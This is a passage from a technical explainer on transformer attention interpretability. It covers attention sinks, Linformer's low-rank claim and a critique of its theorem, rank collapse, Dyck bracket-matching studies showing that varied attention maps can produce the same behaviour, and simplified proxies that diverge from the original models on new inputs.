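3. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales the vector. The huge entries swamp the rest, so different tokens of this kind end up as nearly the same vector and get nearly the same key.
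4. Heads whose queries align with that key attend to those tokens whatever the text is about.

Other models evidently produce attention sinks differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a circuit that produces the sink in GPT-2, but each component of that circuit is missing from some models that still have sinks. An explanation of the sink in one model therefore may not apply to another, even if their attention maps look alike.

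The effect of removing a sink also differs between kinds of model. Diffusion language models start with a text of blanks and fill it in over several steps, and each position can attend to those before and after it. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which these models' sinks moved, appeared or vanished from step to step, and masking the strongest ones reduced performance only slightly. The paper suggests that repeated passes with attention in both directions give information other routes. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same contrast with ordinary language models.

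Idle heads can be harder to identify from attention maps in gated models. In an ordinary model, a column of heavy weight on the first token hints that a head may be idle. But a head in a gated model can spread its attention over meaningful words while the gate reduces its output to almost nothing, and the attention map doesn't show the gate's effect.

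## Linformer and the claim that attention is low-rank

An attention map for n tokens has n² entries, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for the map. In *Linformer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed a form of attention that requires less computation, on the grounds that the maps in trained models are close to low-rank. They supported this claim with a measurement, a theorem and a newly trained model. Each is evidence for something different, and only the measurement is about attention in an ordinary trained transformer.

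### The singular values of RoBERTa's maps

Wang and colleagues took 512-token attention maps from 12- and 24-layer versions of RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT. Some maps came from filling in masked words in Wikipedia text and others from classifying IMDb film reviews. For each map they computed the SVD, added up the singular values from the largest down, and divided the running total by the full sum. Averaged over 10,000 sentences, the results showed a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones in every layer, head and task. The largest values made up a greater share of the total in the higher layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the first few singular values hold most of the information in a map.

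Linformer measured only trained models, but the attention maps of an untrained network may well be approximately low-rank too. Small random weights give small scores, which make the map nearly uniform. If the scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the map's first singular component alone carries about 90% of the sum of squared singular values.

Attention sinks, such as BERT's separators, are another possible source of low rank. When every row of a map puts most of its weight on the same column, the rows are nearly identical and the map is close to rank one, however the head distributes the remaining weight.

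### What the theorem proves

Let P be an attention map for n tokens, and let w be one column of the value matrix, which holds one coordinate of every token's value. Theorem 1 in *Linformer* states that for any inputs and any weights there is a matrix P̃, with rank proportional to log n, such that

‖P̃w − Pw‖ < ε‖Pw‖

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Here ε is the relative error we are willing to accept. The proof constructs P̃ as follows.

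1. Draw a random matrix R with k rows and n columns, whose entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/k.
2. Set P̃ = P RᵀR. Its rank is at most k, because R has only k rows.
3. Apply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection to k dimensions roughly preserves dot products, to w and each row of P.
4. Set k = 5 log n / (ε² − ε³), so that a failure in any of the n rows is unlikely.

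Wang and colleagues present the theorem as a theoretical analysis of their measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on training, language or even softmax. It applies to any square matrix P, including the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, so it cannot explain why RoBERTa's singular values decay.

The proof also contains a mistake, which the identity matrix illustrates. The lemma limits the error in a dot product x·y to ε‖x‖‖y‖, but the proof needs the error to be at most ε|x·y|, which is much stricter when x and y are nearly perpendicular. If P is the identity, Pw is w, and the expected squared error of RᵀRw is (n + 1)/k times the squared length of w. For 512 tokens and k = 128, the typical error is about twice as long as w itself. This example applies to attention maps too, because a softmax head can come as close to the identity as we like.

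The theorem's statement can be made true, but only by letting P̃ depend on w, which makes it trivial. For any matrix P, P̃ = P w wᵀ/‖w‖² has rank one and reproduces Pw exactly. A matrix of rank d can do the same for all d columns of the values at once, because a head's output has only d coordinates per token, however intricate its map is. The replacement matrix fits one text's values and doesn't show which tokens the head connects.

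Even if we accept the formula for k, it guarantees little at the sequence lengths Wang and colleagues measured. For 512 tokens, it gives a k below 512 only if ε is above about 0.29. Their second theorem, about the Linformer architecture, gives a k that need not grow with n. Its proof relies on the score matrix having rank at most d, which is also true with untrained weights.

### What the trained Linformer shows

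Computing an SVD for every map would take more computation than it saved, so Linformer shortens the sequence of keys and values instead. Two learned matrices turn the n keys into k weighted mixtures of keys, and the n values into k weighted mixtures of values. Each token then attends to the k mixtures, so the map has n × k entries. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, notes that this reduces the length of the sequence, not the dimension of the keys and values. A mixture can combine earlier and later tokens, which makes a causal mask hard to apply. The design therefore suits models that attend in both directions better than models that generate text.

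Wang and colleagues trained Linformers from scratch and compared them with a RoBERTa trained on the same text. RoBERTa averaged 92.25 across two sentiment tasks, a question-answering inference task and a test for duplicate questions. Linformer averaged 91.75 with k = 128 and 92.08 with k = 256. A version that used a single projection matrix for all heads and layers scored 92.30. Linformer's speed advantage grows with input length. With k = 128, it ran 1.5 times as fast as a standard transformer on 512 tokens and 20 times as fast on 65,536.

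This is good evidence that a network can learn these tasks without full attention maps, but weak evidence about RoBERTa, because the compression was in place throughout Linformer's training and the rest of the network could adapt to it. Such adaptation seems likely because the version with one projection matrix mixes positions the same way for every text, whereas Lee found that the important directions in ordinary trained models change from text to text.

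To learn whether RoBERTa itself relies on a few directions, a researcher would have to replace its attention maps with low-rank versions, leave every other weight unchanged, and measure how much its predictions change. The test would also have to include new kinds of input, since a low-rank proxy that matches a model on familiar text can still fail on other inputs.

### A map that is 96% rank one

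Discarding a small remainder changed the output of the three-token head considerably. In a larger map, the remainder can hold the entire output. Suppose a head without a causal mask reads 100 tokens, and each token has one partner that no other token shares. Let the map be

P = 0.98 U + 0.02 Π

where every entry of U is 0.01, so that U averages all tokens equally, and Π is a permutation matrix with a single 1 in each row, at that token's partner. A head of dimension 128 can produce this map by giving each partner a score 1.11 higher than every other token's.

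If a vector's entries are all equal, P returns the same vector, so one singular value is 1. If the entries sum to zero, the averaging part of P gives zero, and the rest rearranges the entries and multiplies them by 0.02, so the other 99 singular values are all 0.02. The squares of the singular values sum to 1 + 99 × 0.0004, or 1.0396. The first component accounts for 96.2% of this sum.

| | Full map | Rank-one approximation |
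|---|---|---|
| Weight on the partner | 0.0298 | 0.01 |
| Weight on each other token | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| Share of squared singular values | 100% | 96.2% |
| Output if the values average zero | 0.02 × the partner's value | 0 |

The best rank-one approximation takes a plain average of the values, which removes every link between partners. If the values average to zero over the text, the output is zero. Otherwise, the output is their average, which is the same at every position. The discarded 3.8% contained everything that distinguishes one token's output from another's. This lost signal is small, but the output matrix W_O could multiply it by 50 and make it as large as the partner's value.

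This head has an effective rank of 1 at a 90% or 95% threshold, but 75 at a 99% threshold. Wang and colleagues added up the singular values without squaring them, which gives small ones more influence. On their measure, the first component accounts for only 34% of the total, so their plots would have shown the remainder.

The imbalance is greater with an attention sink. If each token puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.02 on its partner, the first component accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum of the squared singular values. If the first token's value vector is zero, as it nearly is in many heads, almost all of the output still comes from the other components.

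### Rank collapse in pure attention

Theorists have also studied the rank of a transformer's output, a table with one row per token. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that in a stack of attention layers without MLPs or skip connections, the output approaches a rank-one table whose rows are all the same as more layers are added. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output, which creates the residual stream.

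In the permutation example, suppose the head's output replaces the tokens' vectors instead of being added to them, and the value and output weights don't change the vectors' size. Averaging removes all differences between tokens, so only the 0.02 term preserves them, at one fiftieth of their size. After three such layers, the differences are 8 millionths of their original size.

That calculation assumes that the map stays the same, but in a real attention layer it depends on the tokens. As they grow more alike, their rows of scores do too, and the layer mixes them more thoroughly. Dong and colleagues write res(X) for what remains of the table X after subtracting the single row closest to all its rows. For one layer with one head, which turns X into X′, they prove that

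‖res(X′)‖ ≤ (4β/√d) ‖res(X)‖³

where β limits the size of the weights. The cube arises because the differences between tokens enter three times: through the query, through the key and through the values. If 4β/√d is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then to 0.002, and then below one hundred-millionth. It guarantees nothing for large residuals or large weights, though in their experiments collapse was more widespread than the theorem requires.

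Skip connections change this because they give every token's vector a route around the attention layers. Dong and colleagues prove only that, with skip connections, there are weights for which the differences between the vectors survive at any depth. Their simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention does nothing. They also ran trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models on passages from Wikipedia biographies, and found that removing the skip connections made the outputs of all three collapse quickly. The MLPs did not seem to slow the collapse. However, removing the skip connections gave the MLPs inputs very unlike those they had been trained on, as many ablations do, so Dong and colleagues warn against reading much into this result.

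Dong and colleagues also split a network's output into paths, each of which passes through at most one head per layer. In small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters or find the outline of a set of points, paths through a single head did much better than chance, while long paths did barely better than chance. They conclude that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. This conclusion needs some care, because a path's length counts only the heads that pass values along it. The attention maps on a short path can still depend on earlier layers, as an induction head's map does.

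None of this implies that the attention map of a trained transformer is low-rank. Dong and colleagues distinguish the rank of the network's output from the rank of the map, and their theorem covers networks without the components that prevent rank collapse. A head in an ordinary transformer can average its inputs almost uniformly while the residual stream keeps the tokens distinct.

### A function that needs a full-rank head

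The limit that a small head dimension puts on the QK weights can hurt performance. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) studies a simple search task. Given a set of points x₁, …, x_N and a query point y, all of length 1 in d dimensions, the task is to output the xᵢ nearest to y.

One head can output the point nearest to a query if its dimension is d. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. If W_QK is the identity matrix times a large constant, softmax puts nearly all the weight on that point, and the head copies it to the output. This works for any number of points. A head of dimension r < d cannot compute the full dot product, because it compares the points along at most r directions.

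Adding more low-rank heads helps surprisingly little. Amsel and colleagues prove this for a single layer and two perpendicular points, with y drawn at random. Always answering with the midpoint gives an average squared error of 0.5. To get the error below a small constant divided by d + 1, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))

For the original transformer, which had d = 512 and eight heads of dimension 64, the expression is 2²⁵². If a larger error ε is acceptable and d is large, the requirement falls to roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) heads. The proof holds for any rule that each head might use to turn r-dimensional projections of the points into weights, so replacing softmax with another function would not avoid the limit.

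Adding a second layer can help. Amsel and colleagues construct a two-layer network for two points in which each first-layer head has rank one and is right slightly more often than chance, and the second layer takes a majority vote. The number of heads the network needs grows only as d³/ε², but the construction also adds labels to the inputs so that the network can count votes. They conjecture that no low-rank network of fixed size can handle every number of points, whatever its depth.

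Their experiments used standard transformers with MLPs and skip connections, and a version of the task where the model had to find, for each of 16 points in 64 dimensions, the point farthest from it. The best low-rank model, which had five layers with heads of dimension 32, did no better than a one-layer model with a single full-rank head, although it had far more attention parameters. In a separate experiment, they repeated a well-known test in which transformers learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Fewer, wider heads improved accuracy with the same number of parameters.

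These results are about what a head can compute, not what heads in language models do. The proofs depend on points spread evenly in all directions, and text is not like that. Amsel and colleagues also cite work in which engineers replaced the weights of trained transformers with lower-rank ones without hurting performance. But the search task is a counterexample to the assumption that a few directions always suffice, and language models plausibly need to do something similar when they find the item in a text that best matches a query. If each token has a different best match, a head that finds these matches has an attention map close to a permutation matrix, which no low-rank matrix can approximate well.

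### How recent papers interpret singular directions

Serret and colleagues still make the low-rank claim in their 2026 survey. They begin cautiously, writing that attention matrices can have sparse or low-rank structure, but later write that experiments have verified that "the information contained in textual data is sparse and low-rank". The singular values of an attention map do not measure the information in a text, and in the permutation example they do not measure what the head passes on either.

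*AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) saves memory by storing a low-rank version of a language model's keys and values for earlier tokens. Ordinary SVD keeps the directions along which the keys vary most, but variation along a direction in which no query has a component doesn't affect the attention scores. AttSVD therefore weights the keys by the directions of the prompt's queries, and the values by how much attention each token receives, before computing the SVD.

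They compared the two approaches with half the usual memory on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts.

| Qwen3-8B | Full memory | AttSVD | Ordinary SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 51.8 | 51.8 | 43.3 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Finding a passage | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 59.5 | 57.7 | 25.8 |

Both methods kept 64 of 128 dimensions, so rank alone does not determine what a model loses. Ordinary SVD slightly hurt performance at answering trivia questions but greatly hurt performance at classifying questions, which is a reason to distrust compression claims based on a few benchmarks. Keys and values also differ in rank. In another model, Phi-4-14B, the researchers chose the rank separately for each prompt, keeping 99.7% of the sum of squared singular values. The weighted keys needed about 65 dimensions and the weighted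 values about 127.

Abdali and colleagues present these ranks as information about how each head uses its context, but they call that information "geometric, not semantic". The directions are not named concepts, and they mix position with content. They describe a prompt and a head but don't explain a prediction. That is a fair account of what an SVD supports. The benchmark results do involve an intervention, but they show whether the compressed model still performs well, not what any single direction does.

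Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*. They want a detector trained on street scenes in clear daylight to work at night and in bad weather, without relying on accidental cues such as colour. They split an attention map's SVD in two, calling the part with the largest singular values causal and the rest non-causal. They argue that suppressing the small singular values amounts to back-door adjustment, a standard method for removing a confounder's influence from a causal estimate.

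Li and colleagues assume the split. They write that they expect causal features to produce large components and spurious ones small components, and their equations hold only if the model's main directions already match the causal features. As support, they cite the hypothesis that an attention head in a language model needs only a few of its singular vectors for a specific task. Even if that is true, those few directions could carry a spurious cue.

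Their colour experiment used detectors trained on data in which between 75% and 90% of trucks were white. As that share rose, accuracy on trucks went up by 4.2% on similarly biased images and down by 21% on unbiased ones, which shows that the model relied heavily on colour, a spurious cue. A cue with that much influence could easily produce one of the largest singular values, and the method would then preserve it.

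The full detector reaches an average precision of 60.7 over five weather conditions, compared with 57.4 for a variant without the attention-based prompts. But these ablations remove whole modules, and a module can help for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. A test of the theory would delete the large or the small singular components from a trained detector's maps and check which deletion stops it from misclassifying white buses as trucks.

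## Bracket matching: different attention maps, same behaviour

It is hard to judge whether an attention map reveals a model's method on ordinary text, because nobody knows in advance which method to look for. Bracket matching is easier to study because it has a standard algorithm, researchers can easily recognise an attention map that follows it, and they can prove which other maps would work equally well.

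### Dyck languages

A Dyck language is the set of strings of correctly nested brackets. With round and square brackets, "( [ ] )" belongs to the language and "( [ ) ]" does not. The standard algorithm for checking a string uses a stack, a list that changes only at its top. It reads the string from left to right, puts each opening bracket on the stack, and removes the top one when it reaches the matching closing bracket. The depth at any point is the number of brackets on the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

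A language model for these strings has to predict the next bracket. At most one closing bracket is valid at any point, the one that matches the last unmatched opening bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". The model must therefore identify the last unmatched opening bracket, however far back it is.

Linguists and computer scientists use Dyck languages as a minimal model of nested structure, such as clauses within clauses. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, argue for limiting the depth of nesting because sentences rarely nest clauses in the middle of one another more than three deep. The limit also matters for the theory because earlier work had proved that some kinds of transformer cannot handle unlimited depth.

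### An attention map that resembles a stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. In one second-layer head, each closing bracket put nearly all its attention on the last opening bracket that was still unmatched, which is the bracket that would be at the top of a stack. In "( [ ] )", for example, the "]" closes "[" and leaves "(" unmatched, so the "]" attended to "(".

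This model had a start symbol before every string. With two bracket types, it got 93% of strings of 76 to 100 brackets entirely right, and 59% of those with 102 to 126. A version without the start symbol got 15% of the shorter strings right and almost none of the longer ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how often a string's attention maps agreed with a stack. To count as agreeing, at least one head had to point to the correct bracket at every closing bracket they checked. With the start symbol, the maps agreed perfectly at training lengths, but without it they almost never agreed, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where the model's predictions were nearly perfect.

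The stack-like map was therefore associated with better performance on long strings, but it was not necessary for good performance on familiar ones. In the better model, agreement with a stack and accuracy were also correlated at 0.9 or higher across string lengths. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that fall as strings get longer will be correlated.

Yao and colleagues then gave the stack-like map a theoretical basis by constructing a two-layer transformer. The first layer attends to all earlier tokens to compute each token's depth, and the second uses the depths to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Their construction proves that a transformer can match brackets this way, but not that a trained one does.

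### Why matched pairs have to cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) study which attention patterns can solve the task. They use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component of a model at a time. They analyse a two-layer transformer whose first layer has already counted bracket depth, so its output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer must then determine which closing bracket is valid.

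The main argument relies on the fact that inserting a matched pair, such as "( )", earlier in a string never changes which closing bracket is valid next.

1. Take a string that ends with a closing bracket but still has an unmatched opening one. Let v be the sum of the values at the last position, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. (Softmax would also divide by a total, but the normalisation in step 3 makes this irrelevant.)
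2. Insert the same matched pair m times. Every copy adds the same vector s, because the first layer's output is the same for each copy. The sum becomes v + ms.
3. Layer normalisation rescales this sum to length 1. If s is not zero, the result approaches s/‖s‖ as m grows, whatever v was.
4. Two strings with different unmatched brackets would then lead to the same prediction, although they need different ones. A model that is right at every length must therefore have s = 0.

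For example, suppose v is (1, 0, 0) if the last unmatched bracket is round and (0, 1, 0) if it is square, and each inserted pair adds (0, 0, 0.1) to v. Without inserted pairs, the two vectors are 1.41 apart. With 1,000 pairs, they normalise to about (0.01, 0, 1) and (0, 0.01, 1), only 0.014 apart.

The vector s has two parts, one from each bracket in the pair. They cancel only if the two values point in opposite directions and their lengths offset any difference in attention. Since the values do not depend on the query, the ratio between the two attention weights must be the same for every query. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a constant ratio means a constant difference between the scores. This gives what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition:

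(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_r) = 0

Here e_open and e_close are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and e_q and e_r are its outputs for any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket unmatched. A head can give an opening bracket a higher or lower score than its partner, but the difference must be the same whichever of these closing brackets attends to the pair.

The condition restricts attention within a pair but hardly at all between pairs, so a head could attend mostly to square brackets from one position and mostly to shallow brackets from another. Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the first layer's outputs are linearly independent and the attention weights satisfy the condition, some choice of value weights and a six-layer feed-forward block makes the predictions correct at any length.

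No trained model is perfect at every length, so the paper also proves an approximate version for strings of N tokens, in which the leftover from each pair must shrink at least as fast as 1/N. This version requires a very small training loss, because even the rarest string must get good predictions. With two bracket types, equal chances of opening and closing, and 40 tokens, the loss would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the theorem is only a loose guide to what real training produces.

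### Uniform attention on "( [ ] ["

If all the query and key weights are zero, every attention score is zero, so each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The balance condition then holds automatically. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention in both layers can solve the task. The string "( [ ] [" illustrates how.

Suppose the first layer gives each opening bracket a value of 1, each closing bracket −1 and the start symbol 0. At the last position, the head averages these values over five tokens and gets (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/5, or 0.4. A second coordinate, which is 1 for the start symbol and 0 for everything else, averages 0.2. The ratio of the two averages is the depth, 2. Without the start symbol, a uniform average could not distinguish "(" from "( (", because it contains only proportions.

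The second layer has one coordinate for each combination of bracket type and level. A pair's level is the depth just after its opening bracket. An opening bracket adds 1 to its coordinate, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. The table shows the running totals for the two coordinates this string uses.

| Token | Depth | Value | Round, level 1 | Square, level 2 | Valid closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
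| ( | 1 | +1 to round, level 1 | 1 | 0 | ) |
| [ | 2 | +1 to square, level 2 | 1 | 1 | ] |
| ] | 1 | −1 to square, level 2 | 1 | 0 | ) |
| [ | 2 | +1 to square, level 2 | 1 | 1 | ] |

The third row is the most informative, because the two square brackets must cancel to leave the round one. The head gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the four visible tokens. The square brackets cancel, so the average is 0.25 for the round bracket at level 1 and zero everywhere else. At the fourth token, the two unmatched brackets each contribute 0.2. Layer normalisation rescales these averages so that they do not shrink as the string gets longer. The feed-forward block then reads the coordinate at the current depth, which belongs to the deepest unmatched bracket. At the third token, the depth is 1 and that bracket is round, so the block predicts ")". At the fourth, the bracket is square, so it predicts "]".

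A stack-like head would lead to the same predictions with a different attention map. In that map, "]" would put all its weight on "(", and the final "[" would attend to itself. The uniform map is the same for every string of a given length, so it doesn't show how the brackets are nested. All the information about brackets is in the values and the feed-forward blocks.

The proof for unlimited length depends on normalising the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, which a standard GPT layer doesn't do. In Wen and colleagues' analysis of the standard layer, the attention output shrinks towards zero on long strings while the token's own vector does not, so the balance condition no longer guarantees a solution. This matters less at realistic lengths. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained everything else, the models were more than 99% accurate.

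Ordinary training can also produce heads that count by averaging. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models in which as few as one weight in a thousand was non-zero. In one model, a head's value detected opening square brackets, and the head averaged this value over the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth. A later head used the estimate to attend only inside nested lists. The sparsity constraint made this circuit unusually easy to trace, and a dense model may work differently.

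### What one weight matrix can reveal

Analysts also examine weight matrices in isolation, and Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for these, using the lottery ticket hypothesis. The strong form of this hypothesis is that a large enough network with random weights already contains a good smaller network that one can uncover by setting some of the weights to zero.

Any transformer with L layers whose weight matrices are not too large can, with high probability, be closely approximated by deleting some of the weights from a wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights. The proof uses two random layers to imitate each original layer, and prunes the other 2L layers until they pass their input on almost unchanged.

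These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any one weight matrix in the random transformer, we can prune the network in two ways such that the matrix is identical in both pruned networks, but they approximate two completely different transformers. Someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which function the network computes.

The theorem is correct but quite weak as a warning about real models. Nobody produces language models by pruning random networks, and the proof adds an adjustable bypass around layer normalisation. The shared matrix is uninformative because it can belong to a layer that does almost nothing, which an analyst would notice immediately by comparing the layer's input with its output. The theorem also concerns a single matrix, so it does not rule out identifying a model from several matrices together.

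### The maps that trained models learned

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models to test whether training produces the many different attention maps that had been proved to work. The models had one head per layer and were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. Each was tested on whether it could predict a closing bracket from everything before it. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but most of their second-layer maps did not resemble a stack, and the maps varied with the random starting point.

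They compared the maps from 40 training runs by summing the squared differences between the weights in each pair. On the string "[ [ [ [ ] ] ] ] ( ( ( ) ) )", the average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. In a further experiment on 19-token strings, the differences were spread unevenly across the layers.

| Average difference between maps | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
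|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer models | 0.05 | 7.72 | |
| Three-layer models | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| Randomly generated maps | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Later layers can differ more than random maps do because random maps spread their weight over many tokens, while trained heads may concentrate it on different ones. The first layers barely differed, and in the three-layer models their attention was nearly uniform. We would expect this if the first layer averages over the string to compute depth, but a nearly uniform map cannot confirm that it does. The models may therefore have shared the first step of a method and completed it differently.

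The maps also varied little in the models closest to the theory. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to depend only on type and depth, the average difference on the 16-bracket string fell to 0.24. Changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded depth still changed the map. However, these models could not produce a stack-like map for every string. In "( ) (", the first and third brackets have the same type and depth, so they have the same key and must get equal attention from the last bracket, even though only the third is unmatched. The models with an ordinary first layer are therefore better evidence against stack-like maps.

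Those results still differ from what Ebrahimi and colleagues found, perhaps because the experiments were set up differently. The earlier models had four heads per layer, and any one of them could match the stack. They also learned to predict the full set of valid next brackets, while the later models learned from the single bracket that came next. Training can evidently produce a stack-like attention map, but accurate predictions are not a reason to expect one.

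### Training for balance

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. The theory predicts errors on long strings if matched pairs do not cancel exactly, because the leftovers accumulate. To reduce these errors, Wen and colleagues placed up to four nested pairs in front of a string during training and penalised the model for any change in its outputs on the original part. The penalty reduced the measured imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings.

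The improvement is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that balanced attention was the cause. The penalty trains the model to ignore matched pairs by whatever means, and it also exposes the model to longer inputs. Among models trained without the penalty, less balanced ones tended to do worse on long complete strings. This correlation disappeared with strings that could stop partway, although the penalty still helped. Imbalance therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle longer inputs.

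### Readable maps and readable algorithms

An attention map that is easy to interpret can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads attended mainly to closing brackets and others to one bracket type. Neither pattern helps with copying. The residual stream already holds each token at its own position, so a model can copy the string without attention. But a reader could take either pattern as a sign that the model was parsing the brackets.

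These results show that we cannot infer a model's algorithm from one attention map, but they don't rule out finding it by other means. The uniform-attention model is easy to understand once we read its values alongside its map, because it counts brackets and lets pairs cancel. Wen and colleagues say their findings do not contradict mechanistic interpretability that studies whole circuits in a particular model, though a circuit-level explanation may not be unique either. They also count a map as interpretable only if it is stack-like, so a map that fails their test might still fit another simple method.

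### Do larger models vary as much?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-style language models from different random starting points. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention maps. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered the similarity further.

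The variation therefore extends beyond brackets, but it is much less extreme than "nearly random". Even a similarity of 0.70 is hard to interpret, because attention weights are never negative and every causal map has the same first row, so unrelated maps have a similarity above zero. Two heads that attend mainly to a sink would also count as similar, however they distribute the rest of their attention.

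Part of the variation depends on how the model is trained. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the weights from growing too large, made the heads of deeper models more consistent and barely changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream also appeared more consistent than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured it with a different similarity score, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result fits the idea that different heads can combine to produce similar representations.

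Other work suggests that models can develop the same kinds of head in different positions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in different training runs of the Pythia language models. These heads tended to emerge at about the same time, after around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used plots that group tokens by how the heads respond to them, and found very similar large-scale structure in four training runs of a small model. A claim about head 3 in layer 5 may therefore fail in a retrained copy even if a claim about previous-token heads still holds.

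Language models seem to rely on many components at once to match brackets. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that attention heads and feed-forward neurons made separate predictions of the closing brackets. Some components were reliable on a wide range of inputs, while others promoted wrong tokens, and the models made errors when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. In such a model, even a perfectly stack-like head would be only one contributor, and its attention map would not show whether the other components outweighed it.

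*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether attention maps can predict what a model will do on unfamiliar strings. It trained many small transformers to classify bracket strings as balanced or not. *Patterning* (2026), which reuses the task, explains that every unbalanced string in training also had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The two rules give different answers only on new strings such as ") (", which have equal totals but incorrect nesting.

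Models with heads whose attention tracked the nesting were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers then replaced these heads' attention with a uniform average. This made the models follow the rule less often for one kind of head, as expected, but more often for another. The presence of the second kind of head therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the attention pattern used to identify that head made the model less likely to do so.

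## Low-rank and clustered proxies that fail on new inputs

An analyst who plots a head's keys and queries on two axes, or sorts them into clusters, usually assumes that the simplified vectors could replace the originals. Running the model with the simplified vectors tests this assumption. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers they had trained on brackets and computer code. The simplified proxies matched the original models closely on familiar inputs but often departed from them on new ones, a difference the researchers call a generalisation gap.

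### Three ways to simplify a head

Two of their simplifications depend on data, so they ran the trained model on 1,000 of its training sequences and collected the keys and queries of the head they were studying.

- **SVD.** They stacked the keys and queries in one table, computed its SVD and kept the first k directions. The head then computed its scores from keys and queries projected onto those directions.
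- **Clustering.** They ran k-means on the keys and on the queries separately, then replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre. With 16 clusters of each, the head can produce only 256 different scores.
- **One-hot attention.** They kept the original scores but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This requires no data.

All other weights stayed the same. This is the test that was missing for Linformer, which learned its low-rank attention during training.

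Faithfulness was measured in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the proxy's attention weights with the original model's, and is 0 when they are identical. The other measure is how often the proxy and the original model make the same final prediction. The second measure matters more for causal claims, because attention weights can change a lot without affecting the prediction.

### Brackets in new arrangements

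The bracket models had two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of width 32. Friedman and colleagues trained them on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket. The test sets depend on a string's structure, which is its sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "( [ ] )" and "[ { } ]" have the same structure.

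| Test set | Strings | Accuracy of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Training structures with different bracket types | Perfect |
| Unseen structure, short | New structures, up to 32 tokens | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen structure, long | New structures, over 32 tokens | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

Long structures almost never repeat by chance, since 15 pairs of brackets can form more than nine million structures, so the longest string in the seen-structure set has only 30 tokens.

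Unlike most of the models Wen and colleagues trained, these attended mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket. Plots of the second layer's keys and queries suggested how they found it, since a vector's direction encoded depth and its length encoded position, with longer vectors at later positions. This resembles Yao and colleagues' construction, which also matches brackets by depth. The clusters supported the same interpretation, because most query clusters were closest to a key cluster of the same depth.

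With four directions, the proxy matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the same proxy's predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct. Clustering produced a similar gap.

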